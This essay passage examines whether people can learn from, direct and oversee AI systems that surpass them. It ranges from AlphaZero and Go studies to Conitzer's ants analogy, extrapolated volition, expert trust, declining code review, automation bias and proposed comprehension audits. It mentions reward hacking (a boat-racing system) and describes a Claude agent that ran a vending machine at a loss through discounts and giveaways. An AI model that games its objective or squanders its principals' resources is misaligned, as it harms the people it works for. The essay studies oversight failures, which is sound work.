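*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a demanding test of whether an AI system has passed on a discovery. Scientists it has taught should be able to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a similar test, in which a person predicts how the machine would classify new examples. Both tests measure what people can do with an idea, which is more reliable than asking whether they feel they understand it.

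*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) applied such a test to some of the world's best chess players. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Its knowledge consists of numbers inside a neural network, so the researchers first had to find something they could teach.

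AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred and along weaker ones. They looked for a short list of weights that scored the preferred continuation higher than the weaker ones at every step. Such a list may represent the idea behind AlphaZero's plan.

The researchers kept only candidates that seemed teachable and new. To test whether a candidate was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the candidate more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining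 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas, which nobody had described to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
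| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would have been lost. The grandmaster called another move based on this idea "not natural". Of the puzzles about the idea, the grandmaster solved none of four before studying and two of four afterwards.

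Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for that pattern of gains and losses. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but less unlikely than the paper implies. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

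An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "not beyond human grasp". The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because the grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker program had already learned, and they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. It also doesn't show that AlphaZero knows anything people can't learn, since many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar or useless.

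Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong Go programs became widely available the next year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The study used the program KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the best available alternative. A move that gave a 49% chance when the best move gave 52% scored 97 out of 100.

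The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the new programs arrived. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, moves that departed from known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, they improved by 1.11 points while other moves improved by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

Professionals seem to have learned more from the programs than moves to memorise. Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have been useless.

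Comparing play before and after 2016 can't establish what caused the change, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps answer it. Go players with access to the new software improved significantly, but those serving in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not. The paper also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

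Even so, people remain far behind the programs they learned from. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would beat it in about one game in 1,600. Professionals play better because of what they have learned, but they still don't understand the game well enough to supervise the program's play.

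People can keep passing on what they learned from machines after the machines are gone. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people choose ten moves through a network, each worth between −50 and 400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early in order to reach the 400-point moves. Of 600 people in 15 all-human groups, only one discovered it. Another 15 groups each began with a generation of five people and three learning programs, and people in later generations looked at scores to choose whom to copy. In nine of these groups, people in all four later generations used the strategy, although the programs had taken part only at the start. About 30% to 50% of the people in each of those generations could also describe it in words.

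Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery spreads when people are unlikely to make it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. They contrast this with AlphaFold, which has not yet given biologists a new intuition about how proteins fold. Similarly, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a neural network that identified a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with 86.5% accuracy. Doctors knew of no visible difference, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye specialists do no better than chance at telling the sexes apart this way.

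AI systems could help by writing the lessons themselves. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the possible faults in half. Four such tests are enough to find one fault among 16, whereas checking one place at a time could take 15. A program learned this strategy, language models explained it, and participants then tried to apply it to circuits, water pipes and ordered lists.

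People who read the AI's explanations did no better than people who learned from examples alone. Short explanations by human experts helped participants who had started out stronger. Yet AI judges had rated the AI's explanations above expert-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. Ai and colleagues describe the results as exploratory, and current models may teach better than the ones they used. The mismatch between ratings and learning would still worry the minister. If a company trains its AI to write explanations that judges like, her advisers may feel informed but be no better at spotting a bad treatment.

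### Ants in charge of people

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers what happens when teaching fails completely. People can't give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. The humans are willing and do what the ants want, as the ants understand it. They follow different rules in a series of fictional memoirs, and in several of the memoirs a fungus kills off the colonies.

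| Rule for the humans | What they do for the ants | What it costs the ants |
|---|---|---|
| Do only familiar tasks | Build bridges and spear anteaters | Humans never develop science and can't explain why ants are dying |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Breed anteaters and release them beside colonies | Some anteaters eat many ants before humans kill them |
| Study anything, but act only as before | Identify the fungus | Nobody treats it |
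| Only give information | Report where food and predators are | Nobody can explain infection to an ant |
| Take only actions the ants recognise | Lead infected ants away from the colony | A fungicide is forbidden |
| Leave ants and ant hills unchanged | Guard the Earth from bases on other planets | Ants can never move, even if they might have liked to |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | Fly some ants at nearly the speed of light | The wish may not really be theirs |

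The anteater farms resemble the boat-racing system that collected points without finishing the race. But the designers could see what had gone wrong with the boat, whereas the ants have no concept of a farm, so they could not correct the rule even after it had failed.

Limiting the humans to giving information corresponds to proposals for AI systems that only answer questions. This rule prevents the humans from building farms, but the ants can use an answer only if they understand it. Even understanding may not be enough, because an ant that knows where a predator is may still be unable to escape.

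Allowing only recognisable actions can rule out useful ones, and how many it rules out depends on how people describe an action. If a minister must recognise how a drug works inside a cell, she will reject most new drugs. If she only has to recognise that a patient is taking a pill, she can accept nearly all of them, including some that she should reject. A looser description therefore allows more useful actions, but also more harmful ones.

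The analogy makes the human position look worse than it is, because people, unlike ants, can ask what a fungicide is for and suspect that they lack a concept. Conitzer also assumes that human brains will stay roughly as they are, which excludes the extra memory and speed that Deutsch relies on.

### Ways out of the ants' position

Conitzer considers several reasons why people might never end up like the ants. One is that AI may not get very far ahead, perhaps because human intelligence is already near a natural peak. He finds this implausible because humans appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible that people can keep learning, with the help of language, culture and AI, until they understand enough to take part in decisions. But that would mean nothing important is permanently beyond human learning, which is close to Deutsch's claim.

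He cites quantum physics as evidence against that claim, since people still struggle to grasp it intuitively a century after its discovery. The example only partly supports him, because physicists who may lack an intuitive picture of the theory can still explain, adapt and extend it well enough to design lasers and computer chips.

AI might instead become vastly superior in some abilities and remain ordinary in others. For example, it might far exceed people in speed or engineering without producing truly new scientific theories. Conitzer thinks this is more realistic than AI staying only slightly ahead of people. Results from 2026 were mixed in this way. AI systems proved famous theorems, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations its test models designed were useful. An AI might also imitate people very well with little real understanding and still be powerful enough to be dangerous.

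In either case, people would still know some things that the AI doesn't. The same might be true if AI surpassed them intellectually but could not know what it is like to be human. The AI would then need people to tell it how its plans felt to them, as a surgeon needs a patient to say where it hurts.

The last possibility is an AI that isn't superintelligent but could build one that is. People might want to stop it from doing so, or might want its help in giving the next system sensible instructions. Conitzer thinks such help could be useful, but he warns that the helper would probably know as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence.

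If none of these possibilities holds, he suspects that directing a superintelligence well is "philosophy-complete", meaning that people would have to resolve all of philosophy to do it. He borrows the idea from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would solve every other problem in the class.

If moral realism is true, there are facts about right and wrong, and a superintelligence may discover them better than people can. People might then feel safer leaving decisions to it. But those facts could require something people would hate, such as gradually making way for another species. If moral realism is false, there are no such facts to guide the AI in situations its instructions don't cover.

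Conitzer shows that some hard philosophical questions matter here, but not that all of them do. His claim is also about doing the job really well. Governments approve vaccines without first agreeing on moral realism, and the minister can approve most cures the same way. Conitzer doesn't regard the task as hopeless, since computer scientists often find good approximate solutions to problems they can't solve exactly in a reasonable time. He suggests that people might do the same here with the help of less advanced AI, or over a long period of reflection.

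### Directing by ends

The main reply to Conitzer is that people can tell an AI what to achieve and let it work out how. For example, a patient who knows no biology can ask her doctor to make her well and judge the result by whether she can sleep and climb the stairs. Similarly, if ants could ask for fewer ant deaths and count the dead, they would not need to understand fungicide, and they would also notice the harm done by the anteater farms.

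*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a good future with superintelligent AI, develops this reply. Its main character, Alice, runs a company whose research she can't follow. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night looking for better ways to explain the work and present the decisions she has to make. The company is building a huge facility under a mountain range, with equipment unlike anything from 2025, but Alice knows it is a data centre and can ask how it will affect people.

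The essay argues that people need to know only how an AI's actions affect "the variables we are familiar with". It compares them to consumers, who can't make most of the products they own but often notice when one stops working. It also draws a different lesson from the sketch about seven red lines than Wentworth does, arguing that the client should have discussed his larger goals with the expert instead of dictating the lines.

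People who judge a solution only by familiar variables can miss important effects. Around 1930, refrigerator makers began to replace poisonous coolants with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Buyers wanted cold food and no dangerous leaks, and they got both. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody could have discovered this by examining a refrigerator. An AI that understood the chemistry could have told buyers that the new coolant would eventually cause more skin cancer, an effect they would have understood. Directing an AI by specifying ends therefore works much better if the AI also reports, in familiar terms, side effects that nobody asked about.

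People also have to say how much each goal matters. A treatment might add two years to a patient's life but leave her constantly tired. Medical knowledge alone can't settle whether she should take it, but a doctor can describe both outcomes and ask her.

This fails when an option changes what the familiar words mean. Suppose the AI offers the minister a treatment that stops ageing but gradually replaces people's memories over several centuries. She may understand this description perfectly and still have no settled wish for the AI to follow, because she doesn't know whether the result counts as health or whether the person who benefits would be the one who took the treatment.

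### What people would want if they knew more

One proposal for such cases is that the AI should work out what its user would want if better informed. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, suggested that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. "Coherent" means that the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

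In a simple case, a man wants a diamond and picks box A, but a friend who knows the diamond is in box B gives him that box instead. The man would agree at once if the friend explained why. Yudkowsky recognised that other cases would be much harder. He described the distance between a person and their extrapolated wish by how difficult it would be to explain the wish to them. At the greatest distance, the person would find their own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

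In the last of Conitzer's memoirs, humans have set up a Council to determine what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council has decided that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about how to interpret the ants, and nobody can ask the ants.

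Such a wish may be undefined. An ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature, and there may be no fact about what it would want. The minister's wish could also be undefined, even if her intelligence didn't change. Suppose she hears ten arguments about the treatment that replaces memories, and her conclusion depends on their order. If half of the possible orders would lead her to accept the treatment and half to reject it, there is no single answer to what she would want after hearing all ten.

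The AI could choose an order, but then the AI would be making the decision. Conitzer raises a similar worry about the Council. If it decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, that would mainly reflect its own view of what is good for ants. By the test of different wishes, the ants were not directing the Council if it would have sent them into space whatever they had been like. But the test can mislead if there are moral facts, because well-informed people with very different starting points might then reach the same conclusion for good reasons.

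Extrapolating a person's wishes is much safer over short distances, where people can check the result. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient act on what they think she would want, and can ask her when she wakes up. The minister could let an AI act on what it predicts she would want if it can later explain its choice and she can still reverse it.

*What Success Might Look Like* goes further and rejects any goal that an AI would follow for all time, including one the AI derives by extrapolating people's wishes. It argues that people should keep the power to change an AI's values even when the AI is strongly convinced that it knows what they want. People will then sometimes overrule an AI that was right, but they can also recover from a wrong extrapolation if they notice it in time.

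### Relying on experts one cannot follow

Even if the minister directs the AI by setting its goals, she has to take its word for effects that nobody has observed yet. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Almassi notes in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) that Hardwig repeatedly says he believes many things for which he has no evidence. Hardwig can imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world is too large, and his time and intellect too limited, to collect it for all of them.

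Hardwig argues that it can be rational for a layperson to accept an expert's belief if she has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it, even if she could never follow those reasons herself. Thinking for herself could make her less reliable. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the layperson 55%. If she follows her own opinion instead of the expert's in a random fifth of cases, she will be right only 83% of the time.

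Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. If knowledge required one person to hold all the evidence, nobody would have known the result. Eleven experts who had each learned part of a ten-million-step explanation would be in the same position as these physicists.

Such trust is partly blind, because a layperson who could check all the expert's reasons would hardly need the expert. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, proposes how such trust can still provide justification and knowledge. But the minister needs some grounds for trusting one source rather than another. In a later paper, Hardwig (1991) wrote that an expert has to be truthful, competent, conscientious and a good judge of the limits of their own knowledge.

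A willing AI would be as truthful as it could, and it may find it easier than a person does to be conscientious, because it can run the same checks on its thousandth answer as on its first. People can inspect the record of those checks and test whether the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right, though people can check this only for questions whose answers they eventually learn.

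An AI's competence is harder to establish when no human expert can assess its reasons, because people can then judge it only by its results, which can be misleading. For example, the network that identifies sex from photographs of the eye fell from 86.5% accuracy to 78.6% when tested on photographs from a specialist eye clinic. In the clinic's photographs, it correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of those with disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina. A doctor who knew which features the network used might have predicted the drop.

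The network also has no reasons that it or anyone else can state, so Hardwig's first level is missing. It can still be rational to rely on something that works when no one can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered its main mechanism. But they had decades of results with the same drug, and patients who reacted badly could stop taking it.

A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If 1,000 of the AI's treatments have caused no disaster, the minister can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, provided the next treatment is like the others. She might accept that risk for a drug that doctors first give to a few volunteers and can withdraw. The same risk would be far too high for an engineered bacterium that spreads from person to person, because one failure could harm everyone it reached. Before releasing the bacterium,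 she would need reasons that human experts could follow, or a version that they could reliably stop.

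## Human attention and skill

Even when human experts could follow an AI's reasons, they may not have time to read them all. Suppose one of the minister's pharmacologists needs two days to study a proposed treatment properly, so she gets through about 110 a year. If the AI proposes 1,000 a year, she has to either leave most unread or spend less than two hours on each.

Software offers the best evidence on this problem, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change.

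### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to people who work with AI. If people must still do a share *h* of the original work themselves, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the total speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose a job used to take people 100 hours, and with AI they must still spend 20 hours giving instructions and reviewing the result. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times as fast, the job takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6. The speed-up can never exceed 5, because even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 human hours. Running many AI agents at once doesn't raise this limit if every job needs 20 hours from the same people.

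| Speed-up of AI's part | Total speed-up with 20 human hours | Total speed-up with 10 human hours | Gain from halving human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.2 | 91% |

A company gains little by cutting human work when AI is slow, but once AI is very fast, halving the human hours nearly doubles output. The pressure to cut human review therefore grows as AI improves, whether or not anyone has shown that review is less necessary.

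Some cuts to the time people spend on a task are harmless. AI can shorten a review by explaining the work or pointing out errors, and some of the time people spent was never useful. But AI can also add to that time by writing more than a person would have, in a style that is harder to follow.

### Less review for each change

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

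Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero, as in Amdahl's law, would mean that extra code can't replace any human work. At 0.25 it can replace some, but as with any value below 1, more code alone can improve results only up to a limit.

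Much of the extra code may have been worth little, so reviewers may not be the only bottleneck. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The data can't show whether the apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their completed changes within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 proposed changes a month to 44.3. To separate AI's effect from other trends, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about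 1.5.

The company's total output of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

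Since total output had tripled, these shares imply that people commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company has seen little damage from this so far. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers also gave AI's code some scrutiny. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion.

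This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, because developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. A flaw like Heartbleed could go undetected by such a measure for years. He and his colleagues add that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, and that the company may have used AI for safer changes.

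Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in human attention in public AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were common, with the period up to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI and to 46% for changes without them. For accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, the share of changes that people reviewed fell below 30%.

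Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code. If that growth is typical, people wrote at least as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Some of the missing comments may have been about spelling and layout, which software can now correct, so the drop in comments per line probably overstates the loss of attention.

Reviewers report mixed experiences. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Almost half said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted more often than before, and 19% said this happened less often. Meeting authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common for 49% and less common for 26%.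 One interviewee said that colleagues in a hurry wanted approval rather than a review.

But 71% said they now concentrated more on design and purpose, where human judgement is probably worth most. Of those who used AI to review, 78% thought it had improved their reviews and only 4% thought it had made them worse. Even so, they did not find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI reviewers, which would hide some of the benefit. The survey also relies on people's memories of how they worked before AI, and only about 9% of those invited took part.

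### How closely AI companies supervise

AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI under human supervision. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. By this Anthropic means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share for February at under 1%. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

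OpenAI reports that its staff intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues point out that intervention rates don't show whether people understood the work or only responded to an error message. A falling rate would also be ambiguous, since staff intervene less if agents improve and also if staff stop checking the work.

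Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he and his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive. He says he barely looks at raw code. His account is one person's impression, but it suggests that more time would not be enough for researchers who had also lost the skill to use it.

### The practice that supervisors lose

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this danger in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch for faults and take over when they occur. But operators learn to run a plant by running it, so those who only watch lose the practice they will need in an emergency. Supervisors of early automated plants had once done the work by hand, which partly concealed the problem, but their successors would not have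 that experience.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply the same reasoning to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and sum it up as "Oversight degrades the overseer." The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that better AI can weaken oversight, because reviewers have less first-hand command of the work and are less able to catch the system's mistakes.

Weaker oversight can still leave fewer errors, however, if the AI improves enough. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a practised reviewer catches 90 of them, so ten errors get through. A better AI gets one answer wrong, and the reviewer, now out of practice, has a 30% chance of catching it, so on average 0.7 errors get through. Her lost skill matters if the remaining errors are much more harmful than the old ones, or if the system breaks down and she has to do the work herself.

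*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) shows how people can fail to acquire such skills in the first place. In its experiment, 52 developers worked on a task using a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI chat assistant, while the other half had only web search and the library's documentation, according to the programming newsletter Engineer's Codex. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower, and the largest gap was in finding and fixing errors, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs.

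The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that users who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores. AI users also didn't finish significantly faster, though a sample this small could miss a modest gain in speed.

Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the groups at random, so the AI assistant is a likely cause of the lower scores. But they tested beginners once, after one short task, and the assistant used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The experiment can't show whether the gap would persist over a career or whether using AI makes experts lose skills.

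Experts may become less skilled at working unaided after they start using AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths. Doctors found a growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. The clinics did not introduce AI at random, so other changes may explain some of the decline.

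Professional Go players, by contrast, improved after strong programs became available. A player can study a program's moves at home but has to choose her own in a tournament. The developers who delegated their task skipped the part they would have learned from. AI can therefore build or erode skill, depending on whether people still have to do the work without it.

### Trusting the machine too much

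Even people who keep their skills may not use them when a machine has already offered an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

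Right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so wrong suggestions did not cause the whole drop. The experiment didn't measure how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Still, experience only partly protected them from wrong suggestions. The result suggests that the minister should ask her pharmacologists to write down their own assessment before they see the AI's.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that automation bias can reduce oversight to a formality in which supervisors abandon their own judgement. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user can continue to instruct an AI agent and approve its actions while paying only superficial attention to details that need human judgement. This may be hard to see from outside, because a record of approvals does not show whether the user studied each action.

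### Training the next experts

A profession can also lose skills because it trains fewer people. Park argues that this is happening in American mathematics just as AI makes mathematicians more necessary. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a 30% reduction. The government had proposed halving the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much basic research. Congress kept the budget roughly flat, but Park says that months of uncertainty had already led universities to cut back.

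Machines can supply proofs, but people learn to understand mathematics only through years of supervised work, so a country can't produce mathematicians on demand. Even machine-checked proofs require human expertise, because someone has to write the definitions and know what they mean.

His best example is a small neural network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 equals 2. They found that the network had turned addition into rotation around a circle, a method nobody had taught it. They could recognise the method only because they already knew the mathematics behind it.

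Park himself attributes much of the decline to budget cuts, so the decline is weak evidence that AI is displacing mathematicians. He also wants more money for his own field. But his warning about timing doesn't depend on the cause. If a doctorate takes five years, universities that stop admitting students now won't notice most of the missing experts until the 2030s, and will need at least another five years to replace them.

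### Testing whether people understand

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose one remedy, a minimum level of understanding called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, below which human oversight becomes meaningless. Organisations would regularly test whether people understood the work without AI's help, and take corrective action if they did not. Supervisors would need to know enough to check and challenge the AI's results, but would not have to reconstruct all of its reasoning.

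The proposal does not say how to apply such a threshold at a leading AI company, and one threshold would not suit all work. A pharmacologist needs a deeper understanding of an engineered bacterium that spreads between people than of a cream that patients can wash off. Understanding may also decline gradually, with no single point at which oversight stops working.

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure they call a comprehension audit. Independent expert auditors choose an important piece of an AI company's research, such as an experiment or a change to how it trains a model. At short notice, they question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, typically for up to 90 minutes. Those people can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them.

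For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to explain the design, how the main parts behave and why the team made its choices. The team must also be familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field knows. Auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, since a team could otherwise learn the material just before the audit.

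If the team fails the audit, the company must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a department would lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, and companies may not punish individuals for a failed audit.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a company would need. If a share *f* of its projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Even 17 passes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 16%, with 95% confidence.

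No AI company has piloted these audits, and the best support for them is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and relied less blindly on automation. Audits could have that effect even on teams the auditors never visit. But a team that can explain a design perfectly can still miss a faulty step in it.

Audits would also slow companies down. The meeting is short, but staff would have to read enough of AI's output throughout the year to be ready for it. This would restore some of the human hours that companies have an incentive to cut under Amdahl's law. A company that adopted audits when its rivals did not would fall behind them. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory external audits the strongest answer to this pressure, and to auditors' temptation to please the company that pays them.

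An easier measure is to have the people who commission the work check it first. Developers told Newman and colleagues that it helped when authors had to go through AI-written code before asking others to review it. Checking still takes human time, but an author who knows what the code is for may need less of it.

### Legal duties of oversight

Governments have begun to require human oversight by law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. The EU has delayed these requirements until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

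In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Overseers miss errors, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so wrongly. Green argues that the policies also make matters worse, because officials can justify adopting a flawed system by saying that a person is watching it, and then blame that person when it fails.

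His criticism fits the mammogram results. A law can require a radiologist to be aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not stop her from following a wrong suggestion. The criticism applies somewhat less to Article 14 than to a rule that merely puts a person in charge, because Article 14 also places duties on the designers. Someone still has to test whether a design makes oversight possible.

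AI agents make the duty harder to fulfil. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small office vending machine, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version, with another AI agent as its chief executive, lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. An overseer might have accepted any one discount, but the losses came from a month of such decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to agents, and note that many agents won't count as high-risk.

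Green would require an agency to show that oversight works before it adopts a system. The minister could do this by planting known errors among the AI's proposals, as airports do with images of weapons in X-rays of luggage. If her pharmacologists caught 30 of 50 planted errors, she could estimate their catch rate at 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. The exercise would also give them some of the practice that Bainbridge feared supervisors would lose. It wouldn't show how they would handle an error that nobody had thought to plant.

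She could also tell the AI to propose fewer treatments. *Human-controllable AI* suggests limiting the speed or scope of an AI's decisions to match what supervisors can handle. If her staff can study 110 treatments a year, she could ask for the 110 most promising instead of all 1,000. She would lose any good treatment that the AI ranked too low, but her staff would no longer approve treatments because they had run out of time to study them.

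### Executives who do not read the work

The obvious objection to these remedies is that executives have always directed work they do not read. The head of a software company doesn't inspect its code, and a minister doesn't read laboratory notebooks. They set goals, choose managers, ask questions and judge results. On this view, the reviewers who now concentrate on design and purpose have just moved into a management role.

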